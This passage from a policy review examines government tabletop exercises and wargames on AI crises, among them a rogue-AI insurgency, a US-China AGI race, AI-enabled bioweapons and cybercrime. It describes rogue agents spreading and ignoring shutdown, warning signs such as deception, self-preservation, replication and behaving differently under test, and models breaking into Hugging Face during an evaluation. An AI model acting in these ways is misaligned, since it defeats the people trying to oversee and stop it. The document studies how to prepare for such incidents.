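An example with invented numbers shows why the group's decision depended more on whether China was responsible than on which suspect was most likely. Suppose the advisers put the odds at 45 percent for China, 30 percent for a rogue AI and 25 percent for terrorists. If they act against China because it is the most likely suspect, they have a 55 percent chance of being wrong and confronting a country whose help they wanted. Smith and colleagues list the same question first among their key issues: who was responsible, and was China involved?

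The decision depends on more than how likely each suspect is, because the two possible mistakes do different kinds of damage. If Washington mistakes a rogue AI for a Chinese weapon, it may start a war while the AI agents keep spreading. If it mistakes a Chinese attack for a rogue AI, it may share details of its damaged networks with the attacker and leave Taiwan exposed. A cautious adviser would therefore want to wait for better evidence about who attacked. But participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive.

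Some participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The government would still regret isolating a data centre that turned out not to be compromised, because doing so cuts off any hospitals, banks and companies that run on it.

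Players focused on attribution partly because the designers withheld the attacker's identity in turn 1 and made attribution one of the questions for the group. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* gives some support for the concern using a different story, in which China exploits American anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks. Players in those seven games also struggled to identify who was responsible in time to act, although the same organisation ran both exercises in the same format.

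Turn 2 of Robot Insurgency gives a better idea of how much attribution helps. By then the participants knew the attacker was a rogue AI, which kept them from fighting the wrong enemy. But many of them still thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, because the AI had already spread so far.

Knowing that an AI carried out the attack is also only a partial answer. Participants wanted to know where the agents came from or who owned them, and whether the attack was accidental or deliberate. The published scenario names no developer, and the facts participants received in turn 2 fit either an American or a Chinese one. The difference would change how Washington talks to Beijing. If the agents came from an American company, Washington would be asking Beijing to help clean up an American accident. If they came from a Chinese laboratory, some advisers would suspect that the loss of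 control was a cover story.

### From suspect to partner

After the reveal, participants in every run said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, meaning a discreet line between the two governments, set up before any crisis so that officials on both sides could become familiar with the danger and would already know whom to call. Participants also asked for plans to bring in other countries quickly, since they doubted diplomats could set up such arrangements during the emergency.

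This is a large change for one week of game time. Threatening Beijing makes sense if Beijing can call off the attack, but participants learned that no government was directing the agents, so a threat could not stop them. China also had networks to secure and probably faced the same problem.

Participants still feared that China or another government might take advantage while the United States was busy with the attack, and they asked for flexible ways to deter it. This fear is reasonable, but it brings back some of the conflict that turn 2 seemed to have removed. Chinese officials who saw American forces go on alert could conclude that Washington was exploiting the crisis, or that it had released the agents itself. A government in this position would have to deter another country while cooperating with it. Participants named both needs, but the report contains no plan for combining them.

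The fixed script also makes the change of direction look easier than it would be in a real crisis, where the first week's decisions would shape the second week's options. A group that called for mobilisation against China in the first meeting could still ask for China's help a week later as though nothing had happened. An exercise could capture this constraint by having someone play Beijing and respond to what Washington had already done.

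Only one group pointed out that the agents in turn 2 would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and it asked for secure channels that would still work. Nearly everything else the participants wanted depends on such channels, because coordinating with allies, companies and China requires messages to arrive unaltered. A back channel over networks the agents controlled would fail when the two governments needed it most, or might carry forged messages.

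### Shutting machines down

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the agents might already control, and to disconnect critical infrastructure before the agents reached it. They doubted that the government could do either. A general shutdown would also stop water pumps and ambulances, so the groups wanted a selective one. For that, the government would need to know which cyber-physical systems are in use across the country, which are vulnerable, and which company can turn each one off.

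Participants had little of this information. To decide which infrastructure to protect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list names whole industries, so it doesn't help much in choosing which particular systems to disconnect. Participants also didn't know how much their emergency measures would harm the economy and people's lives, and asked for estimates.

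Shutdown switches were the most concrete proposal. Some participants thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, because an agent that controls a robot's software could ignore or disable a software switch. Others pointed out that a great many companies would have to build in the switches, including foreign manufacturers, since many of the robots come from abroad. Two groups discussed security and civil rights, since an intruder or the government itself could misuse a switch that can disable any car or drone in the country.

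Participants also expected the agents to have damaged infrastructure so badly that operators might be unable to recover it, so they wanted backups for finance, food and health care that operators could switch to. Backups are useful whether the attacker is China, a criminal gang or an AI, so the government doesn't have to identify the attacker before using them. But they are expensive, because operators have to build them years in advance and keep them isolated from the networks they would replace.

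In turn 1, the two groups that discussed the public mainly wanted to avoid panic. In turn 2, they disagreed about what people might do for themselves. Some participants favoured a kind of civil defence, in which civilians might even destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached a consensus, but both agreed that the government would need a clear message whichever course it chose.

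Many participants believed that the United States had not thought through a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. This is informative, particularly from people who had held senior posts, because it shows that people who might attend a real crisis meeting did not know of a plan they could use. An agency may still have one.

### Understanding the agents and fighting back

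The agents stayed silent, so participants had to guess their aims. The groups asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motivations and psychology, partly so that somebody could communicate with it. This is a natural request from people who deal with foreign governments and need to know what the other side wants, but it may not suit an AI system so well. An agent could seize factories because it is pursuing a badly specified task, because controlling resources helps with almost any task, or because its training produced an objective that nobody has identified. It might have nothing to negotiate about. The request to establish whether the attack was accidental or deliberate has a similar problem, since an agent can plan an attack carefully without any person having intended it.

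Participants wanted the government to be able to capture copies of the agents and study them quickly. They were unsure who would do the work. Some suggested a team inside government, while others preferred a standing arrangement with AI companies, which have most of the expertise. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the agents were doing.

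All four groups wanted to attack the agents in turn 2, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. Vermeer told Vox that people tend to offer such "wild options" as though they were viable. His own paper, published a month after the Robot Insurgency report, examines three drastic global technical measures, including shutting down the internet, that the United States might try alone and at short notice.

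Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread around the world. Sweeping measures would damage the power, communications and computing that people need to keep responding. They make sense only if they hurt the AI more than they hurt everyone else, which is hard to know beforehand. Other governments could also mistake some of these measures for the start of a war. This strengthens the participants' case for a back channel to China, because a country that acts without warning might provoke a nuclear-armed rival. Vermeer considers only the most extreme incidents and leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so his pessimism doesn't extend to an outbreak caught early.

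In every run, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted a plan for developing these quickly during an attack. Vermeer assesses an extreme version of this idea, in which specialised AI tools would hunt for a rogue AI. He considers these tools more targeted than the other measures but speculative, and warns that people could lose control of them too. The participants also asked for rules of engagement for an AI opponent. Such rules could at least settle before an attack who may authorise a drastic countermeasure and what evidence that person needs.

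Vermeer's paper also recommends planning and coordination before a crisis and, above all, preventing the scenario. The participants agreed with him about planning, but they had much less to work with on prevention because their exercise began with the crisis already under way.

### What the script leaves out

The published Robot Insurgency scenario begins with the deaths in Los Angeles and does not explain how people lost control of the agents, what the developer knew or decided, or what warning signs came first. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published three months before the Robot Insurgency findings, covers much of what the scenario leaves out. It lists deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs that researchers have already identified in advanced models.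 According to the report, detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with limited checking by independent evaluators. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

They found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A company could see worrying behaviour and have no agreed point at which to call the government. Robot Insurgency avoids this difficulty because its 26 deaths would meet any threshold. In a real case, officials might spend the most valuable days deciding whether they had an emergency.

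Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. The designers put participants in roughly that position in turn 2, so it was reasonable for them to feel that little could be done. Their reaction does not show that little can be done about loss of control in general. If the scenario had started earlier, they could, for example, have delayed a model's release, restricted its access to networks, or required the developer to report a failed test.

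At least two of the runs included backcasting to the time before the attack, which could have made up for the late start. But the backcasting that Smith and colleagues describe is about shutdown switches in networked products. Participants redesigned the robots, not how a company trains, tests or releases the AI. Changing those practices would have addressed an earlier cause, but nothing in the story directed participants to them.

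The developer's absence also made the participants' questions harder to answer. They wanted to know where the agents came from, what they were trying to do and how to get a copy to study. If the agents were based on a company's model, that company might have the training records, the test results and a copy of the model. An adviser's most useful first step could be to identify the company and call its engineers. In the report, AI companies appear as a source of talent for analysing the agents, but hardly at all as a possible origin of the problem.

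Leaving the cause open makes sense in a short script. A detailed account of the failure might have drawn the group into a technical argument about whether it could happen, or let them dismiss it as one company's mistake. Omitting the cause also puts experts and beginners on a more equal footing. But participants who aren't told how the agents escaped can't judge how likely such an escape is, and they learn little about what to ask a company that says its systems are safe.

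Smith and colleagues plan to vary the scenario in future runs, perhaps by letting participants analyse and attribute the attack quickly or by giving them better-protected infrastructure at the start. This is a sensible way to find out which investments would change the outcome, and it could show whether attribution belongs at the top of the list. But these variations improve the government's tools without changing the starting point. A version that began a month earlier, with a company's engineers unable to explain what their agents were doing, would better test whether officials can recognise a loss of control before it kills anyone.

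RAND's later report, *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The five scenarios include a cyber crisis, energy crises in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, and a scenario about business and civil society, but not Robot Insurgency. The report is meant for company leaders and civil society groups as well as policymakers. It also covers breakdowns in which social legitimacy and economic stability might collapse along with technical control.

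## What do they do when the scenario begins with China?

The Robot Insurgency groups worried in their first meeting that China was behind an attack, then asked for its help in their second. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario starts with news of China's plans rather than an attack, and participants have to decide how much those plans should frighten them. RAND published the findings on 14 October 2025.

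### A plan in Beijing and a claim at home

In turn 1, the US intelligence community reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion programme meant to achieve AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

The participants therefore had two technical claims to judge, as Predd and colleagues note in their report on the six runs. China's timetable implied that AGI was a year away, and the company said it had already arrived. Girven describes the first turn slightly differently, with China announcing its programme. The difference would matter in a real meeting, because a public announcement might be a bluff or a way to attract engineers and investors. A secret decision is harder to dismiss as a show, but American analysts might have misread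 it. Neither would show that China could reach AGI in a year.

The company's claim would be easier to check because Washington could send engineers to test the system. But the company wants support, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

Participants spent much of the discussion on what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. A government could share some data within weeks, though anyone who later stole a model trained on it might get some of that data too. New power plants usually take years to build, so looser energy rules would do little to counter a 12-month Chinese programme. They would help more in a longer competition, but that would also give governments less reason to take emergency measures.

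Participants also wanted a framework for how the government deals with companies that build advanced AI, so that the two could collaborate more as the technology became more powerful. The company's request gave Washington some bargaining power, because it could offer support on condition that outsiders test the system or that the company show it can shut the system down. An official worried about loss of control would want conditions like these settled before the government provided any money, since it would have less leverage afterwards.

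### Speed up, or come to terms?

Participants disagreed about what to do, which Predd and colleagues attribute to differences in what they feared most. Those who thought falling behind China mattered more than threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasised safety risks were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an entente with China, an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance, because they thought this would better protect people in the long term.

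As RAND describes them, neither turn includes any sign that an AI system is unsafe, such as a model deceiving its developers or escaping their control. Participants who raised threats to humanity probably brought that concern with them, and those who played it down heard nothing in the scenario to change their minds. The exercise therefore seems better at revealing an existing disagreement than at helping to settle it.

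The split resembles the trade-off central to Abraham and colleagues' game model, since one group thought the value of coming first was large and the other thought the harm from a catastrophe was. But the model treats each country as a single player with one view of the risks, and these participants disagreed while advising the same president. A president might respond to divided advice by funding a crash programme and opening talks with Beijing at the same time. Chinese officials would see both, and might reasonably take the spending more seriously than the talks.

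Nobody played China, so participants could recommend an entente without hearing what Beijing would ask for in return, which might include an end to American restrictions on advanced chips. They could also recommend acceleration without a Chinese team speeding up in response. Both recommendations probably looked simpler to them than they would to a government that had to carry them out.

Every Robot Insurgency group ended up wanting China's cooperation. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues link interest in an understanding with China to the participants who stressed safety. Different people took part, so the comparison is rough, but the difference between the scenarios probably explains much of the contrast. Cooperation is an easy choice when an AI is already harming both countries, but it looks like a sacrifice when the harm is only a forecast and a rival may be about to pull ahead. Unfortunately,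 to prevent loss of control, governments have to act before the harm starts.

In its August 2026 paper, CNAS recommends parts of both approaches. It calls for diplomatic channels with China and with US allies to discuss, among other things, AGI's possible emergence. It also wants Washington to make sure that American resources and technology don't help China's AI development, and to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's progress towards AGI. That exercise would need a Chinese team even more than Two Moonshots does, because the success of an intervention would depend heavily on how Beijing retaliated. Beijing might also find out about the exercise, which would make the diplomacy harder.

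### How long a lead lasts, and how much time is left

The participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought the first to build AGI would gain a lasting lead, or first-mover advantage. They debated how US security would suffer if China built AGI before an American company did. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such a lead would last and what advantages using AGI would bring over the longer term.

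Suppose China will reach AGI in 12 months and the United States in 15. If each country's system is useful but can't be used to hold the other back, China has a tool that America lacks for three months, which could be unpleasant but is temporary. If the first AGI can rapidly improve itself or disable a rival's laboratories, China could make its lead permanent. An official who expects a temporary lead would make only modest sacrifices to close the gap, while one who expects a permanent lead might accept almost anything, including a higher risk of war.

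Predd and colleagues found that participants' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but could undermine stability between the United States and China. Instability here means that one side feels pressure to escalate or strike before the other does. A cyberattack on Chinese data centres is an obvious example of such an option, although it does not appear in RAND's published summary.

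Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they meant different things by AGI. Someone who thinks of AGI as software that can do most office work will expect companies and armies to spend years learning to use it, while someone who thinks of it as a system that quickly becomes superhuman may expect the important decisions to be over in weeks. Given the same intelligence briefing, the two can disagree about whether the president must act immediately.

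Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. During those processes, intelligence analysts record their doubts, lawyers object and engineers ask for another test. If officials skip these steps because they believe there is no time, they lose their best chance of finding out if they are wrong.

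The participants' request for better information is easier to support, because it is useful whichever group is right. Officials need to know how close China is if they want to race, and whether China is keeping to the agreement if they want an entente. Participants stressed that the government must understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and Girven lists credible technical verification among the themes common to the six runs. CNAS recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that leading systems cross.

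However, officials would learn little about loss of control from performance thresholds, because these measure what a system can do and not whether its developers can stop it. The company in turn 2 could report its results truthfully and still have no reliable way to correct the system that achieved them. Government evaluators would have to test for that separately, and a race gives everybody a reason to delay those tests.

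In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, China deploys an AI system for cyber operations that is superior to what the United States has. Girven named the scenario in October 2025 as the subject of a future report, and RAND published findings from six runs in March 2026. The scenario resembles the "wonder weapon" on Mitre and Predd's list, because one state already has the advantage and the other has to cope with it. Unlike in Robot Insurgency's second turn, a government directs the dangerous AI, so officials can treat it as a new version of a familiar problem. The problem would be the same even if the AI worked perfectly for Beijing, so players can learn a good deal about falling behind without learning anything about losing control of AI.

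### An exercise that reaches China by way of a laboratory

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran an exercise in Washington on the sidelines of a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that opens with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a frontier AI laboratory. The possibility that China has discovered AGI comes up only later, along with signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure.

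Before the crisis began, participants went through the institute's research on AI risks, including malicious use, system failures and cybersecurity. They then played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. This is a useful change from RAND's format because somebody in the room had reason to see American accusations from Beijing's side, and the American side couldn't assume that China would accept its account of events.

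The opening also gives officials a laboratory where the trouble may have started, which Robot Insurgency does not. They can ask what the system did, who noticed and whether anyone can still turn it off. Once foreign interference appears, the same evidence could mean that the laboratory has lost control of its system or that an intruder is directing it. The company might prefer to blame an intruder, since a foreign attack is less embarrassing than losing control of its own product.

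Participants argued about how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the incident, and what the law and ethics allowed. Containment is the question most specific to an AI accident, but participants had to divide their attention between it and three questions that come up in almost any international crisis. The institute doesn't report what the teams decided, so it is unclear whether they kept their focus on the laboratory or shifted it to China when the possible Chinese AGI came up.

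One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and that writing one to cover them all seemed impossible. The Robot Insurgency participants had also complained about the lack of a plan. If one manual can't cover everything, that may be a reason to plan for tasks that many crises share, such as reaching the right people at a laboratory. The institute said it would use the results in research on loss of control and human oversight.

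### An AI plays Beijing

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, hosted members of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China. A bipartisan group played Washington against an AI agent called Red Kraken, which played Beijing and responded to them. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent's designers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

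CSIS calls the event a tabletop exercise, but it was closer to a wargame than RAND's sessions are, since it had two sides and a rule for deciding who won. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) lists Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul and Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández among the participants. Organisers asked reporters to leave before play began so that lawmakers and staff could speak more freely, so public information about the play comes mainly from the hosts.

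In summer 2027, China holds its largest military exercise yet around Taiwan and effectively quarantines the island. American officials can't tell whether Beijing is applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. US intelligence suspects that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that run them. They also had to judge whether moving US forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

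The date was chosen for dramatic effect. Defense One reports that US spy agencies assessed earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. But the cyber threat has a real basis. US officials say Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, has spent years gaining access to American infrastructure to be able to disrupt it during a conflict.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten attack surfaces, meaning places where an attacker could do damage. The five traditional ones were ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were credential targeting, misinformation, sensor manipulation, logistics optimisation and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a surface if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

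The game lasted three moves. In the first, the American team spread its defences widely and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days while trains and planes kept running. In the second, the Americans protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers with their customers, including the government. In the third, the Americans still defended a broad front. The agent shifted from disrupting systems directly to corrupting the information people use to make decisions, attacking undefended AI-enabled software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo.

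### What the tokens can represent

CSIS's account doesn't include the number of tokens, so the numbers in this example are invented. Each side has 20 tokens. Washington places its tokens first, Beijing responds, and a lead of one or two leaves a surface undecided.

| Attack surface | Washington | Beijing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports | 4 | 7 | Beijing wins |
| Maritime awareness | 2 | 0 | Undecided |
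| Freight rail | 3 | 0 | Washington wins |
| Airports | 3 | 0 | Washington wins |
| Roads | 1 | 0 | Undecided |
| Credential targeting | 2 | 5 | Beijing wins |
| Misinformation | 1 | 4 | Beijing wins |
| Sensor manipulation | 1 | 0 | Undecided |
| Logistics optimisation | 1 | 4 | Beijing wins |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 0 | Undecided |

Beijing wins four surfaces and Washington two, although they have the same resources. Washington has to defend places that Beijing never attacks, while Beijing can ignore rail and airports and concentrate its tokens on other surfaces. To be sure of losing nothing against an attacker with 20 tokens, Washington would need 18 on every surface, or 180 in all. In real cyberdefence too, a defender that tries to protect everything ends up protecting much of it badly, so it has to decide which losses to accept.

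They are worse at representing what a loss would mean. Each surface counts as one win, but losing the ports for five days might delay an army, while losing on misinformation might do little or might turn the public against the war. CSIS had to supply such consequences separately. The surfaces are also independent in the token count, although in reality a stolen password could get an attacker into the ports, the railways and the logistics software at once.

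A better AI model is also hard to represent. The simplest method would be to give its owner more tokens. With 25 instead of 20, Beijing could place five on prompt injection and win a fifth surface. That would represent an AI that lets hackers do more of the same work. To represent an AI that found a new way in, the table would need an eleventh row that the defender didn't know about when placing its tokens.

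Loss of control doesn't fit these rules. Suppose Beijing's five tokens on credential targeting stand for AI agents that steal passwords. If Beijing decides to end the attack, it puts those tokens somewhere else on its next move. Agents that ignored the order and kept spreading would be tokens that neither player could move. They might attack Chinese ports as well as American ones, so both sides could lose the same surface, which can't happen under the margin-of-three rule. Prompt injection comes closest to loss of control, because an operator's AI system stops doing what the operator wants. But a hostile government is then instructing the system, so there is still somebody to deter.

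CSIS's article opens with OpenAI's disclosure that models in a cyber evaluation had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to complete their test. No government ordered that attack, whereas Beijing directs every attack in the game. It would be unfair to fault the exercise for this, because CSIS built it to study cyber coercion, in which one state uses disruption to slow another down and pressure its leaders. The House Committee on Homeland Security describes a similar purpose in *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), including examining what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. The article's opening deserves more criticism, because a reader could easily take the game as preparation for incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

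### How far to trust the agent, and the lessons

One session can't show how effectively a trained agent mimics Beijing, although CSIS concludes that this one did. Red Kraken found gaps in the American defence, which is useful whether or not Chinese planners would have chosen the same ones. But its training material included past Chinese operations and CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy. Its first move resembled Volt Typhoon, and its whole campaign fitted a theory of coercion that CSIS finds persuasive, but both resemblances may simply reflect what the designers put in. A better test would be to have experts on the Chinese military play Beijing in the same scenario, without seeing the agent's moves, and then compare their choices with the agent's.

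CSIS wants Congress to fund more of these games across government and to test draft laws against an AI opponent. An agent can play the same scenario hundreds of times, which would help with the very small samples behind most findings about these exercises, though it might repeat the same bias each time. CSIS suggests building agents to play Russia, Iran, North Korea and non-state actors. Designers could also build one to play an AI system that nobody directs, although they would have no doctrine and few past operations to train it on.

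Several of CSIS's other recommendations would help against an uncontrolled AI as well as against China. CSIS wants federal contracts and grants to require limits on what AI agents may do, tested ways to return to an earlier version of a model, backups that nobody can alter, and procedures for working by hand. A port that can run without its scheduling software is safer whether that software was corrupted by someone working for Beijing or by an AI acting on its own. These measures resemble the "no-regret" steps that Robot Insurgency participants looked for, and it is encouraging that they came out of a scenario entirely about China.

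McCaul, who led the members' participation, drew a different lesson. The House Committee on Homeland Security quotes him as saying that it was time to gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race" and use the technology to defend the systems Americans rely on. The exercise supports using AI for defence, but it less clearly supports seeking a decisive lead. In the published account, the American team got into trouble because of what it left undefended, not because it had a weaker model. McCaul had also received extensive briefings on AI beforehand, so he may already have held this view.

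His remarks show the same uncertainty about time that divided the Two Moonshots groups. Before play began he said China was three to five months behind, but in the committee's press release he said it was "no longer months behind us". He may have been speaking loosely, because he also said even three to five months was not very long.

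## What do they do when the crisis begins with an accident, a crime or an economic shock?

RAND's Viral Uplift scenario starts when a virus that someone generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to get similar biological weapons. Shenk and colleagues report on ten runs with 119 participants, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

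The accident involves the virus, while the AI does what its users want, so Shenk and colleagues describe the exercises as being about misuse. This is easy to overlook because people also use the word "accident" for an AI system that behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. The two kinds of accident need different remedies. Better laboratory safety might keep a virus from escaping, but it wouldn't help a company whose model ignores instructions.

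### Restrict the models or pursue the people?

The participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought governments should restrict AI models or pursue particular groups that might misuse them. Restricting models might mean requiring developers to test for dangerous biological knowledge or check who is using their most capable systems. This can stop people whom intelligence agencies have never heard of, but it can also slow down vaccine researchers, and it does little about models already in circulation or from abroad. Pursuing particular groups leaves most scientists alone and relies on tools governments already have, such as surveillance, sanctions and arrests, but it works only if the government can find the groups in time.

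Participants also debated whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, and the answer affects which approach makes more sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 organisations in the world could already attempt to build a biological weapon. If AI only makes those 20 faster, intelligence agencies can keep watching them. If it lets another 2,000 groups try, the agencies will miss most of them, and restricting the models becomes much more important.

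Restrictions also have to hold, and the exercises suggested that governments probably can't contain advanced AI capabilities, according to a short summary by ThinkTankWeekly, a site that digests think-tank reports. The summary also says that participants consistently put resilience first, including more medical countermeasures, and that the debate pointed to a need for both restrictions and resilience.

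Participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This made sense for a divided group because it helps whether the outbreak comes from a terrorist, a government or a careless laboratory. They also wanted better intelligence and counterintelligence, and a way to monitor the spread of the technology.

In a loss of control, where an AI system acts on its own, there may be no group to arrest or deter, but tests before release and limits on access could still prevent the problem. An official who concluded from Viral Uplift that governments should go after the people would therefore have learned a lesson that applies poorly to a rogue AI.

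The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, used a deliberate attack in a similar exercise at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. NTI (2025) describes the exercise as the fifth in a series for senior leaders from government, industry and civil society. It lists as a finding that the fictional pandemic is a plausible bioterror scenario. A game can't establish whether its own premise is plausible, so this finding depends on what the technical and counterterrorism experts already knew.

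NTI also concludes that AI tools for biology are lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the harm they could do. If both are true, AI is both a force multiplier and a game changer, because governments would have more groups to worry about and the groups they already watch would be more dangerous. That supports combining the two approaches, though governments would still have to decide how much legitimate research to slow down.

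### European ministers and the model they paid for

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, whereas most participants in the Robot Insurgency runs were analysts.

RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, and used RAND's Day After method, with two turns. Their stated purpose was to help senior officials engage practically with AI risks, so they were at least as much training as research.

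The scenario is about FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. The government has funded and publicly backed its developer, and criminals are now using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn 2, a competing model appears with equivalent capabilities, few safety constraints and open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model.

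In turn 1, the ministers have some leverage because the attacks depend on one company's product. They could press the company to close criminals' accounts, add safeguards or limit access to the most dangerous functions. In turn 2, criminals can switch to the open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies. Restrictions on FlowGPT might still slow criminals who lack the skill or hardware to run their own model. But the restrictions could also send law-abiding customers to a less safe competitor and weaken a company the government has spent money to support.

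### When does a crime wave become a national crisis?

The officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Police and security agencies deal with criminal cyberattacks every day, and it was unclear at what pace and scale AI-enabled attacks would become a national emergency. Shamir and colleagues found that, without clear triggers, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand.

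Somani and colleagues had identified a similar gap in preparations for loss of control, and senior officials in the European sessions struggled with it in a cybercrime scenario.

Thresholds for involving ministers are hard to set. Suppose criminals use FlowGPT to attack 300 small businesses in one week and two hospitals in another, forcing both hospitals to close their emergency departments. A threshold based on the number of attacks would be met in the first week, and one based on harm to the public would be met in the second. Neither would be met if a model had copied itself outside its developer's systems but hadn't yet hurt anybody. A threshold for loss of control would have to be based on the system's behaviour, such as an attempt to avoid shutdown or a copy that the developer can't account for. European governments could therefore adopt good thresholds for AI-enabled crime and still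 have none for loss of control.

### Acting against a national champion

The government's support for FlowGPT's developer made the decision much more awkward. To act against the company's interests, ministers would have to admit a governance failure and accept the political and economic damage of opposing a strategic asset. Two Moonshots, as Predd and colleagues describe it, ends while an American company is still asking for government support, whereas the European exercise starts after a government has agreed to provide it.

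A minister in this position has a reason to prefer the mildest interpretation of the evidence. The designers built this conflict of interest into the story, so participants unsurprisingly discussed it, and the exercise can't show how often real governments face it. But it does draw attention to how a government's own investment discourages it from acting, which is easy to miss in the China scenarios.

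The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks independently, and had to rely on assessments that the company provided voluntarily and that might be biased. They therefore wanted the government to have its own technical experts and a structured way to get information from developers. Shamir and colleagues note that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to obtain more information. Although this money makes a minister reluctant to confront the company, the contract can require the company to share its test results.

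Independent experts would help if the company is playing down a danger it knows about, but less so if it doesn't understand its own model, since government testers might not understand it either. FlowGPT also draws attention to tests of how much a model helps a criminal, which would provide almost no evidence about whether the developer can stop the model.

### Protecting hospitals, warning the public and telling allies

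Officials couldn't decide which systems to protect first because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were to AI-enabled attacks. The Robot Insurgency groups had a similar problem when they resorted to listing whole industries. Suggestions in the European sessions included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems. Simulating attacks is the more durable remedy because it exposes weaknesses that any attacker could use, including one with an open-weight model.

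Participants made more progress on public communication than the Robot Insurgency groups, which had mainly wanted to avoid panic. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. For example, a hospital can act on a message that identifies the software it needs to update, but a family can't do much after hearing only that AI-enabled attacks are increasing.

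Participants also argued about whether to share threat intelligence only within small groups of trusted countries or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Wider sharing helps more defenders, but it may also show an adversary which weaknesses are still unfixed. Ministers in this scenario might warn a potential adversary, whereas in the China scenarios they are meeting because of one. Negotiations were too slow during the crisis, so participants wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

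They also saw the crisis as an opportunity, because it brought the attention, money and political will needed for lasting preparations. This fits RAND's expectation that governments will make AI policy mainly in response to crises. But governments tend to prepare for the crisis they have just had, which after FlowGPT would mean spending on cybercrime.

The European scenario is about misuse, since criminals direct the AI throughout. In turn 2, however, officials encounter one of the hardest features of loss of control, which is that nobody can withdraw the system. But an open-weight model does nothing until someone runs it, so the police can reduce the attacks by arresting enough of the criminals, which would not work against a rogue agent that can keep itself running.

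RAND has also tried to help officials with such decisions outside an exercise. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) provide questions to guide policy on AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. The questions cover private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. They offer a framework for making decisions and don't report what players did, though they recommend that policymakers continue to wargame scenarios. They too focus mostly on malicious actors misusing AI. Two of their other recommendations, more AI expertise inside government and more resilient infrastructure, would also help against an AI that nobody directs.

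### When the players run companies and charities

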